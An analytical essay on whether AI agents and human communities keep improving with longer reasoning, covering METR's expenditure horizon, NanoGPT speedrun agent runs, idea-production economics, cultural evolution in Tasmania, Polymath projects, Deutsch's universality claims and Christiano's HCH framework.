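METR did not test the newest models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, as The Decoder noted in *METR introduces a new metric*. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers both, but in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The models started from 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5's best run had closed 41% of the gap to the human record after a day, at 3,010 steps, and 82% after 8.7 days, at 2,726. Opus 5 went from 36% to 54% in 2.9 days.

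So the newest models can keep making substantial progress well past the first day. But these are the best results from 153 runs of 18 models, and there is no estimate of what the human record cost, so they don't give an expenditure horizon. Prime Intellect also reports that no run produced a fundamentally new method.

Agents can sometimes beat a human record with enough computing power. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments over two weeks, which took about 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, which beat the human baseline of 2,990 at the time.

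The expenditure horizon is defined only if the agent's returns diminish faster than people's. An agent that kept finding improvements at $250 each would stay ahead of people whose improvements cost $2,500 each, so the curves would never cross and the horizon would be undefined. METR says it could then describe the agent by the cost of each further 1% improvement, as it does for people.

### Running out of low apples

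METR based the measure partly on a simple model from *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026). In the model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. A robot picks cheaply but can't reach the higher branches, while a person is slower but can reach every branch.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements. An agent can find 20 of them at $250 each, while people can find all 100 at $2,500 each. The agent finds its 20 for $5,000 and then stops. People with the same budget find two, and they catch up with the agent at $50,000, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. The table also shows what happens if people take over once the agent has finished.

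| Total budget | Agent alone | People alone | Agent first, then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| $50,000 | 20 | 20 | 38 |
| $205,000 | 20 | 82 | 100 |
| $250,000 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The agent does $50,000 worth of human work for $5,000, but spending another $5,000 on it adds nothing, because it has already found every improvement it can. People still have to find the rest, so using the agent cuts the cost of finding all 100 improvements by only 18%.

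The starting point also matters in this model. If people have already found half of the improvements of each kind, the agent adds only 10, but the total reaches 60, which the agent could never have reached alone. If another copy of the agent has already worked through the problem, the agent's expenditure horizon is $0, even though it is as capable as before.

Cunningham and Shetty's full model also makes improvements harder to find as fewer remain. Let λ be the share within the agent's reach, x_A and x_H the spending on the agent and on people, and r_A and r_H the rates at which each finds what is left. The share still to be found is

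λe^(−r_A x_A − r_H x_H) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term covers improvements that both can find, and the second covers those that only people can. However much the agent spends alone, the share remaining never falls below 1 − λ. It is cheapest to use the agent first and switch to people when its spending reaches

(1/r_A) · ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)].

If λ = 0.2 and the first improvement still costs $250 for the agent and $2,500 for people, the switch from the agent to people comes at about $12,500. By then the agent has found about 18 of the 20 improvements it can find, and the next one would cost about $3,060 from either the agent or people. People working alone catch up with the agent working alone at about $56,000, so the simpler example gives nearly the same answer.

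Some evidence suggests that agents behave this way. Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, in which an agent spent about two days improving a small language model's training. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, for a gain of around 11%. Karpathy had missed these changes, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking research. The scale of Cunningham and Shetty's model is much less certain than its shape. They value an agent's work on such problems at about a week of professional labour in one place and about a month in another.

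The model assumes that the agent has a ceiling, so its ability to reproduce crossing curves is no evidence that real agents have one. It also assumes that finding one improvement never brings another within reach. People's discoveries clearly can bring new improvements within an agent's reach, as Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge. If an agent's own discoveries did the same, λ would rise during a run, and a second run could find things that the first couldn't. A reflection-based takeoff would need something like this. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, λ rises only when agents help to build better AI models, which is feedback into AI research through training.

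### Larger tasks and more compute per task

Agents have been spending more on each task, but this alone doesn't show that their returns are getting worse. Redwood Research separates two possible causes. Agents may be taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or the cost of using agents may be rising relative to the cost of having people do the same task.

Suppose human work costs $100 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $5, or 5% of the human cost. If a newer model does a ten-hour task for $50, spending has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human cost, so a similar step could follow without making the model more expensive relative to a person. If the newer model instead costs $50 for a two-hour task, spending has risen to 25% of the human cost. Another fivefold increase in that share would make the model more expensive than a person.

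Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) estimates such costs from a METR chart of how agents' performance rose with spending. People cost about $120 per hour of work, whatever the task's length. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks, but about $120 on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task therefore cost about $240 in total, roughly 25 times the $10 for a 45-minute task, though it was less than three times as long. Redwood Research's guess that doubling a task's length takes eight times the budget would put the increase fairly close to that, at about 19 times.

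Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and may be several times too high. Correcting them would change the point at which GPT-5 became as expensive as a person, but not the ratio of 25, as long as the prices were off by the same factor at both lengths.

Ord also finds that models able to do longer tasks tended to cost more per hour of human work. He takes this as moderate evidence that unsustainable spending drove part of the progress METR had measured. Redwood Research suspects instead that most of the progress in 2025 came at a roughly constant fraction of what a human would cost. Ord's comparison doesn't settle the question, because it covers few models, none newer than GPT-5, and the correlation is weak. A commenter on Redwood Research's post suggests checking whether the cost of a task has been doubling faster than the length of the tasks that models can do.

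This dispute is about changes from one model to the next, but a takeoff by thinking alone depends on what happens as a single model's budget grows. By Ord's figures, GPT-5's cost relative to people's rose about ninefold between 45-minute and two-hour tasks.

### Crossing curves and ceilings

Whether people overtake an agent in a test doesn't show whether the agent has a ceiling. The three curves in the first section all became worse value than people at some budget, but only one had a ceiling. An agent with a ceiling can also stay ahead throughout a test. If the agent in the apple-picking example could find 80 improvements instead of 20, it would have found 40 after $10,000, against four for people, with no sign of slowing down. It would stop finding them at $20,000, and people would pass it at $200,000.

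The long flat stretch in GPT-5.5's curve is better evidence of a limit than the crossing, but the test described earlier, a fresh run from its best solution, would be better evidence still. If GPT-5.5 had already found everything it could, the fresh run would add nothing, as in the apple-picking model. RE-Bench gives some reason to expect an improvement, since more attempts kept helping there after single attempts had levelled off. Each attempt may find only some of what the agent can find. In that case, more attempts would keep helping for a while even if there were a ceiling.

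People's returns may also diminish eventually. METR's estimate of $2,500 per 1% covers only one halving of training time, and METR doubts that the cost would stay as stable over a wider range. The estimate is also for a community of 38 speedrun contributors, who could start from one another's published records and sometimes got ideas from talking to each other, whereas each of METR's agents worked alone from a single record.

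## Do human communities get further the longer they reason?

Human communities have solved problems, sometimes over centuries, that every individual who tried had failed to solve. One person alone usually gains much less from extra time. Communities are therefore the best available example of limited reasoners who keep improving together. But a community that works on a problem for centuries also gains members, books and instruments, so its progress doesn't measure the effect of longer thinking by itself.

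### One person with more time

A forum commenter on *cot scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* claims that if a more capable person could solve a problem in about a month, someone who can't solve it in 20 years probably won't solve it in 40. The commenter thinks extra time can only partly make up for lower ability, and expects AI models to level off in the same way.

Another commenter replied that doubling the time is too small a step if returns are logarithmic. A fairer test would compare 100 months with 10,000, and it isn't obvious that someone who fails in 100 months would also fail in 10,000. The arithmetic supports this reply. Going from one month to 20 years takes almost eight doublings, and going from 20 years to 40 takes one more. If each doubling brought the same gain, someone would gain only about an eighth as much in the second 20 years as between the first month and the twentieth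 year. Failure after 40 years is therefore likely whether returns are logarithmic or reach a ceiling.

Nobody can watch one person work for 10,000 months, which is more than 800 years. One participant in the thread says the time people spend thinking about one problem ranges from two hours to a whole career, a factor of less than a thousand. That is too low, because a 40-year career of 2,000 hours a year is 40,000 times as long as two hours. The same participant points out that persistence and ability tend to go together, so comparing people who spent a career on a problem with people who gave up would overstate the effect of time.

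The commenter who doubts that individuals gain much from more time still thinks science advances linearly, at least on problems within human ability, because people can often reduce a hard problem to simpler ones.

### A theorem that took 357 years

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. He left a proof only for n = 4. Leonhard Euler dealt with n = 3 in the 18th century, and by 1839 other mathematicians had proved the cases n = 5 and n = 7. Ernst Kummer then used his theory of ideal numbers to prove the claim for a large class of exponents at once. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed a general proof in 1994.

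Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about eight years, but he built on decades of earlier work. Starting in the 1950s, Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura proposed a link between two kinds of mathematical object, elliptic curves and modular forms. In the 1980s, Gerhard Frey suggested, and Kenneth Ribet proved, that any counterexample to Fermat's claim would contradict this link. Wiles then proved enough of the link to rule out a counterexample.

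A problem's difficulty therefore depends on what people already know. Fermat's Last Theorem took Andrew Wiles, an exceptional mathematician, eight years in the 1980s and 1990s, but proving it in 1637 would also have required inventing most of the theory he used. Nobody knows whether Fermat could have done all of that alone in 357 years. The earlier example, in which storing five lemmas made an impossible search easy, shows the same effect on a much smaller scale.

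### How new knowledge depends on old

Economists describe this kind of accumulation with a simple equation. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gives a version that he takes from Charles Jones:

dA/dt = g · p · A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, p is the number of people and g is each person's research productivity. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, zero if they make no difference, and negative if they make new ones harder, for instance because people have already found the easy ones.

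With a constant population and φ below 1, the solution is

A(t)^(1−φ) = A(0)^(1−φ) + (1 − φ) · g · p · t

In the long run, knowledge grows as t^(1/(1−φ)). The table shows the result for several values of φ. The third column gives the approximate increase in total effort needed for ten times as much knowledge, once the starting stock no longer matters.

| φ | Growth of knowledge, constant population | Effort for ten times the knowledge | Steady growth if population grows 1% a year |
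|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | cube root of time | × 1,000 | 0.33% a year |
| 0 | proportional to time | × 10 | 1% a year |
| 0.5 | square of time | × 3.2 | 2% a year |
| 0.8 | fifth power of time | × 1.6 | 5% a year |
| 1 | exponential | depends on the starting stock | none, growth keeps accelerating |
| above 1 | infinite in a finite time | finite effort is enough for any level | none, infinite in a finite time |

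The last column follows from dividing the equation by A, which gives knowledge a growth rate of g · p / A^(1−φ). This rate stays constant only if A^(1−φ) grows as fast as the population, so if the population grows at rate n, the constant rate must be n/(1 − φ). If the population stops growing, the growth rate of knowledge falls towards zero, but knowledge still rises without limit.

Knowledge rises without limit for every value of φ, however negative, so ideas can keep getting harder to find without knowledge ever reaching a ceiling. But this follows from the equation's form, in which there is always something left to find. Replacing A^φ with 1 − A/A_max would give a ceiling at A_max, and replacing it with e^(−A) would give logarithmic growth. All three forms could fit the same data over a limited stretch of history.

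In the equation, people and time are also interchangeable, so a hundred people working for one year add as much as one person working for a hundred years. Kremer discusses a more general version in which productivity per person depends on population. The economist Simon Kuznets thought larger populations would be more productive per head because they allow more contact between thinkers and more specialisation.

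### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as growth divided by the effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which corresponds to a 7% fall in research productivity each year (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). Conversable Economist describes a similar pattern in agriculture, where the number of researchers has risen while productivity growth has slowed. For the United States as a whole, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years (quoted in Warsh, *The great productivity stagnation*).

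These figures measure proportional growth, so research productivity stays constant only if a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing exponentially, which requires φ = 1. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether this is the right benchmark. If chip density doubles every two years, it rises about a millionfold in 40 years. With 18 times as many researchers, each would then be adding nearly 60,000 times as many transistors, so by that measure ideas have become far easier to find.

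The equation can reconcile the two measures. Effort on chips grew by about 7% a year and density by about 35%, so 1 − φ is about 0.2 and φ about 0.8. For the whole economy, research productivity halved every 13 years, a fall of about 5.3% a year. If the economy's productivity grew by about 1.7% a year, φ would be about −2, and a constant research effort would raise productivity only as the cube root of time. These rough calculations attribute all the growth to research, but they suggest that a community's returns can diminish severely without reaching zero. This matters for the test of comparable cost, because a system with diminishing returns can still keep pace with people whose returns diminish as fast.

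One reason for diminishing returns is that newcomers have more to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argues that as knowledge accumulates, people must study longer or specialise more narrowly, and then rely on teams to combine what they know. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors produced their noted work rose by about six years over the 20th century. A research career that starts at 31 instead of 25 and ends at 65 is 15% shorter.

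Specialisation keeps this burden from growing as fast as knowledge itself, but somebody still has to see how the specialists' results fit together. Wiles, for example, had to understand several large theories well enough to connect them. If the most important remaining discoveries required more knowledge than anyone could learn in a lifetime, and teams couldn't combine it, a community would reach a limit even if its recorded knowledge kept growing.

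### Population and the pace of progress

Kremer used population to measure technology in periods that left no economic statistics. He assumed that before industry, better technology let the land feed more people, and population grew until incomes fell back to their old level. With φ = 1, this implies that population grows faster as it gets larger, which it did for most of history. The growth rate was below 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from then to 1600. It reached about 2% in the 1960s, then fell as rising incomes led to smaller families.

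*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* also describes extremely slow technological progress for almost all of the roughly 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Kremer's population figures imply about 460 billion person-years of life between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, compared with about 250 billion between 1900 and 1990. The comparison is rough, because foragers may have spent a much smaller share of their time looking for new ideas. But it suggests that progress depends on more than the total time people have had to think. What they already knew and the conditions they worked in must have mattered a great deal.

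History alone can't easily separate the effect of time from that of population, because both increased together. Kremer found that the calendar year predicted population growth poorly, but that an exponential function of the year could displace population as a predictor at some growth rates. He therefore looked for places that had the same amount of time but different populations. Rising seas separated several regions around 10,000 BC, and the regions had almost no contact with each other until about AD 1500. The last column of the table gives the predictions of his simplest model, fitted to the Old World.

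| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Predicted density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. Chance alone would produce this order one time in 24. The inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller than Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. These cases suggest that 11,500 years of thinking can produce very different results, depending on how many people share it. But the cases are few, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and domestic animals. The model also predicts less than a sixth of the density that Kremer gives for the Americas.

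### Why a community might forget

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a mechanism by which a small community could lose skills it once had. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but some learners do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

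Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much the copies vary. Skill rises if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577). If α/β is 7.5, for example, this threshold is about 1,000 learners. With 4,000 learners, skill rises by 1.37β per generation, while with 800, Henrich's estimate for Tasmania, it falls by 0.24β.

The term ln N appears because the community keeps the best of many attempts, as in the earlier calculations for AI models. The gain per generation therefore grows only logarithmically with the community's size. But the gains add up, because each generation starts from the best result of the previous one. Above the threshold, skill rises in proportion to time and without limit, even though no learner is better at learning than their ancestors were.

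That holds only if α/β stays the same as skills improve. Henrich expects it to be higher for complex skills, which are harder to copy. A population of fixed size would then stop improving when copying errors cancelled the gains from its best learners. It would need about 2.7 times as many learners to sustain a skill level where α/β is higher by one. Better teaching or written instructions could have the same effect by making copying more accurate.

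Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. One Tasmanian site had three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Henrich also cites the disappearance of fish bones about 3,800 years ago as a sign that Tasmanians stopped fishing, though he acknowledges that the older bones may have come from seals' stomachs.

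Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) disputed both the evidence and the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They say bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians certainly stopped making, and that making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing its end on a rough surface. Tasmanians later made woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. In the model, population size has no effect on skill if people learn only from their parents, and they argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents.

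Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy the most skilled person only some of the time, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same. The effect disappears only if they never copy that person. The paper cites evidence that people in small societies learn first from their parents and later from others who do better. This answers the objection about parents but not the evidence that Tasmanians kept skills harder than the one they lost.

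Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another explanation, and only two found an effect. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations among 40 farming and herding groups. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census figures instead of the number of people who exchange information, which they consider the relevant measure. The objection is reasonable, but a proper test of the hypothesis would need an independent measure of this contact. In *Reply to Henrich et al*, Vaesen and colleagues said that they did not rule out a role for population size, but rejected using it to explain the archaeological record.

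Tasmania also appears in Kremer's comparison, so it can't count as independent support for both arguments. If Henrich's explanation is right, the losses depended on the size of the community and the accuracy of its learning, and more time would have made the losses worse.

### Groups in experiments

Experiments can hold climate and history constant. In one, Maxime Derex and colleagues put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and the students tried to draw an effective arrowhead or fishing net over 15 rounds of a computer game (Science News Explores, *Bigger groups make better tools*). Larger groups improved their designs more often, according to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*. But Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the same data in *Group size and cultural complexity* and concluded that larger groups did worse.

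Other experiments also gave conflicting results. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), successive groups built paper planes, and the smaller populations improved most. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes an experiment by Muthukrishna and colleagues with harder tasks, such as tying complex knots, in which people did much better over successive generations when they could learn from five predecessors instead of one. Having several teachers may matter more on hard tasks, where any one teacher is likely to have missed something.

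The evidence that groups beat individuals is more consistent. In *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees*, groups of chimpanzees given an hour with an apparatus found an average of 4.3 times as many ways to get a reward from it as lone chimpanzees did. In a similar experiment with young children, every group succeeded at the third level of difficulty, while only a few lone children reached the second. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that groups could make more complex virtual artefacts than any isolated person in the same time. Large groups did best when their members were only partly connected.

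However, a group gets more total thinking time than one person working for the same number of hours. As with long and short AI runs, a fair test would equalize the total by giving one person eight hours for every hour that eight people work together. With more time, a lone child might have reached the third level or might have stayed at the first.

Groups can also make progress without much understanding. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews experiments in which solutions improved over successive generations even when participants didn't know why the solutions worked. Copying the successful ones was enough. However, Derex and Boyd found that reasoning was important for producing innovations, so selective copying and reasoning probably both contribute. A community's improvement over time is therefore weaker evidence for the power of reflection than it may seem.

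The Polymath project comes closer to isolating reflection, because its participants needed no new instruments or observations. In 2009, the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to look for an elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about patterns in high-dimensional grids. After 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments, and Gowers thought they had essentially succeeded. But participants already knew the theorem was true, because other mathematicians had proved it by a different method, and nobody measured how long one participant would have taken alone.

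A later Polymath project shows how individual and collective work can combine. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. The project lowered this bound to 4,680. James Maynard, working separately, then found a new method that lowered it to 600, and the project used his ideas to reach 246 in 2014. The group was very good at improving existing methods, but the two largest conceptual advances came from individuals. Improving these methods further probably won't lower the bound to 2, because they can't overcome a general obstacle called the parity problem on their own.

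### Civilisation as the problem-solver

François Chollet, the AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize, argued in a 2017 essay that most of our intelligence lies outside individual brains, in civilisation's tools and shared knowledge. He concluded that improving one brain, human or artificial, wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion. He argued that civilisation already improves itself, but at a roughly linear pace, because each improvement runs into limits elsewhere in the system. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) quotes and disputes the essay.

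The history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports Chollet's premise that individuals depend heavily on what others have built, but it doesn't follow that progress must be linear. Chip density has grown exponentially, and for most of history Kremer's measure of technology grew faster than exponentially. Linear growth would have no ceiling either, so even if Chollet is right about the pace, his argument counts against a rapid takeoff but not against unbounded improvement.

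Morning Coffee replies that one model can run as thousands or millions of agents, which might form a problem-solving community. It also criticises Chollet's claim that no person has ever designed anything smarter than themselves, because something that has never happened can still happen. If civilisation does most of the problem-solving, what a community can build is more relevant than what an individual can, and Chollet's claim doesn't address that.

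### What came with the extra time

When a human community works on a problem for longer, other things usually change too. It gains more people, new generations replace old ones, and writing preserves more of what earlier generations learned. Better instruments and further experiments also provide new facts.

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler tried to fit a circular orbit for Mars to Tycho Brahe's observations and found a discrepancy of eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He knew that Tycho's measurements were too accurate to be off by that much, so he gave up the circle and eventually found that the orbit was an ellipse. Ancient measurements were accurate only to about ten arcminutes. With those alone, Kepler would not have had this reason to reject the circle, even if he had thought for much longer.

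New generations may help because they lack their predecessors' habits, which has little to do with accumulated thought. Similarly, Tan and colleagues' fresh AI runs improved on solutions where old sessions had stalled. Even pure mathematics, which needs few observations, has had new people and better records. Mathematicians have also used computers to check cases that no person could check by hand, as in the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem.

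A controlled test would keep the same people, tools and observations and change only how long the people reason. The Polymath projects came fairly close for a few weeks or months, but nobody can keep a community unchanged for centuries, so we can't reliably estimate how much of human progress came from reasoning for longer. The human record does support the claim that people with limited memories, short careers and imperfect understanding can form a system that solves problems far beyond any of them.

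The record can't rule out a ceiling either. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, so any ceiling on what a community can prove lies above it, but it is a famous example partly because they succeeded. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, dates from 1742 and still has no proof. Nobody can tell from its age whether it needs another century of work or is beyond what any human community could prove.

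## Is there a threshold above which a reasoner can work out anything?

History can't show whether some problems are permanently out of reach, but two people have approached the question theoretically. The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, holds that people can explain anything that has an explanation. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether a large enough team of ordinary people could follow any reasoning if each of them thought only briefly. If Deutsch is right, or if the answer to Christiano's question is yes, there is a threshold above which a reasoner is limited only by the time and memory it can get, while reasoners below it still have a ceiling.

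### The jump to universality

Deutsch's model is inventions whose range suddenly becomes unlimited. In a writing system with one picture per word, each new picture adds one word. An alphabet can write every word made from its sounds, including words nobody has yet spoken, according to Fourmilab's review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Computer designs made a similar jump in the 19th century. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine to print mathematical tables. He then realised that a machine that could punch cards for its own later use, and choose which card to read next, could do any calculation a person could.

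Beyond that step, computers can be faster or have more memory, but they can't compute more things. Deutsch told Naval (2024), in *The Deutsch Files II*, that this would be true even of computers brought by visitors from Alpha Centauri, unless quantum theory is wrong.

In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch writes that a general-purpose computer can emulate anything a physical object does, "provided it is given enough time and memory". Brains are physical objects, and a person with pencil and paper can follow any program. Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) concludes that people can think anything an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, apart from limits of speed and memory that technology can remove.

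David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people have already crossed a threshold for explanation that chimpanzees have not. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them. If we lack something that no computer could supply, then part of the world has no explanation, and he regards that view as little better than believing in the supernatural.

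### Enough time and memory

The proviso about time and memory obscures the question of how much of each is needed. The proof-lister from the first section runs on a universal computer, but in practice it still can't find a 50-symbol proof. Deutsch partly answers this in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) by reserving the word "universal" for computers that can emulate others without impracticably large resources. But emulating a good reasoner with reasonable resources requires having its program, and a system that is trying to become a better reasoner doesn't have that program yet.

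In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs all possible programs side by side, gives shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks their outputs. On problems with checkable answers, it is slower than the best program by a roughly fixed factor, which doubles with each bit of that program's length. If a human community's way of solving such problems fitted into a 1,000-bit program, the procedure would stay within a fixed multiple of the community's computation at every level of difficulty, but that multiple would be about 10^301. So a universal reasoner can stay within a fixed multiple of the community's computation and still be useless if the multiple is too large.

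One commenter on the forum post raises a similar objection about memory, arguing that only a machine with infinite memory is truly universal, so there is no jump to universality "because there is no jump to infinity". Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. That is a fair answer for a person with a growing library, as long as they can still find and use what is in it.

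The step from computing to explaining is harder to defend. One commenter points out that someone with endless time and a huge notebook could compute an enormous number by rote without understanding the result. Another replies that Deutsch treats universal computers and universal explainers as different things. That is true, but it means his argument from physics covers only computing, so the claim about explaining needs its own support. Deutsch is more tentative about that claim. He calls it a guess that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and says only that he knows of no plausible argument for levels in between.

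### Truths that might be closed to us

Two philosophers have argued that human minds probably have such limits. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor reasoned that any mind has some built-in structure, which restricts the hypotheses it can consider. The true hypothesis about some subject may not be among them.

In "Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?" (1989), Colin McGinn called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to understanding that theory. He thought human minds are closed to whatever links the brain to consciousness. He argued that introspection acquaints us with consciousness but not the brain, while the senses show us the brain only as an object in space, and nothing we observe there ever requires consciousness to explain it.

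Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism doesn't work against McGinn, who thought the missing link was an ordinary natural property that human minds can't understand but a different kind of mind might. Deutsch's better reply is that if another mind could understand the theory, people could in principle run that mind as a program. Critics can answer that the people running the program still wouldn't understand the theory themselves. One commenter on the forum post makes roughly this point, but allows that a person whose brain gradually gained new hardware might come to understand anything.

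What a system can work out depends more on whether a right answer can be recognised than on who understands it. A mind closed to some mathematical idea could still list candidate proofs until a checker accepted one, so the theorem would take longer to find but would remain within reach. No checker exists for theories of consciousness, so a mind closed to the true theory could write it down by chance and have no reason to keep it. If McGinn and Fodor are right, closure would therefore limit a system most in subjects where the only test of an answer is whether it makes sense to someone.

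### A tree of people who each think briefly

Christiano's version of the question concerns a team. In 2016 he described a person, Hugh, who has limited time to answer a question but can put other questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh is therefore consulting copies of himself, who can consult further copies, forming a tree. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, for "humans consulting HCH".

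Suppose the question is whether 113,327 is prime. Hugh knows that if it isn't, it has a divisor between 2 and its square root, which is about 336.6. He gives each of ten copies a tenth of the candidates from 2 to 336, and each copy splits its share among ten more. The 111 people in the tree do at most four divisions each. None of them finds a divisor, so Hugh can answer that the number is prime.

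The tree's performance is limited by how well its members divide up the work. If everyone passed the question on unchanged, the tree would grow forever and never produce an answer. For a 100-digit number, the method above could take about 10^50 divisions, so someone in the tree would need to ask whether a faster test exists. Mathematicians have found such tests, but the tree's members would have to find one too, unless Hugh already knew one.

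Christiano has guessed that a ten-level tree of people, each of whom has one day and can ask ten questions, might start with no knowledge of calculus and work out general relativity. He added that most people are less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who would do three million years of thinking between them, far more than physicists needed to get from before Newton to Einstein.

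### What the tree would have to match

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether "large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning", or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. To make this precise, he compares a question-answering system A, such as the tree, with an arbitrary computation C, and requires A to know everything C can be said to know.

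No fixed system could manage this for every C, because there are always more sophisticated computations. Christiano therefore lets A's resources grow with the complexity of C, and writes the result as A[C]. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. In a comment, he sets the target that, for some constant k greater than 1, an optimised tree with budget kn should outdo an optimised tree with budget n. Unlike Deutsch's threshold, his therefore limits the resources A can use.

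The comparison also needs an observer with beliefs of their own. Let 𝔼 be the observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ those of A and 𝔼² those that someone ascribes to C. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

A dominates C if an observer who learns what both believe adopts A's beliefs. The family A[C] is *ascription universal* if A[C] dominates C for every C, under every reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to C.

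Suppose a program C outputs 1 for 113,327 and would have output 0 if the number were not prime. We can reasonably ascribe to C the belief that 113,327 is prime. About one in twelve numbers of this size is prime, so a tree that had done no checking might put the chance at 9%. An observer who knew that C was reliable would trust C over the tree, so the tree would fail the test. If the tree checks the possible divisors, it also becomes practically certain that the number is prime, and the observer gains nothing by looking at C.

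A commenter objected that a system's outputs never determine what it believes, because the answer depends on assumptions about its rationality. Christiano doesn't need a single answer, since A must do at least as well as C under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs, but he admits that "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition. The result also depends on the observer, since a tree built from copies of Alice can't be universal for someone who knows facts that Alice doesn't.

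The hardest case for the tree is a program that works but was found by trial and error. There may be no argument for its success that people could follow. Christiano thinks a careful enough reasoner could still learn from the program's record when to trust it and what its internal quantities mean, but he calls this speculative. He is more hopeful about a reasoner f that designs a better reasoner g. If the tree understands everything f knows, it also understands why f expects g to work, and can use this to understand g. A system that improved its own methods by reflection would need to repeat that step many times.

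Christiano does not prove that any tree of people is universal, and he doubts that the practical versions he lists would be universal without some further mechanism.

### Insights that don't divide, and errors that spread

Some problems may need one person to hold a great deal in mind at once. Nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day, so if each person in the tree has only a day, none of them will be fluent in it. Defenders of HCH reply that a person who thinks for a hundred years also proceeds in short steps, choosing each new question based on earlier answers, and that Hugh can do the same. But the long-lived thinker also builds up habits and intuitions without writing them down. Each person in the tree starts fresh and has only what others have put into words, much like a language model that begins each session from its notes.

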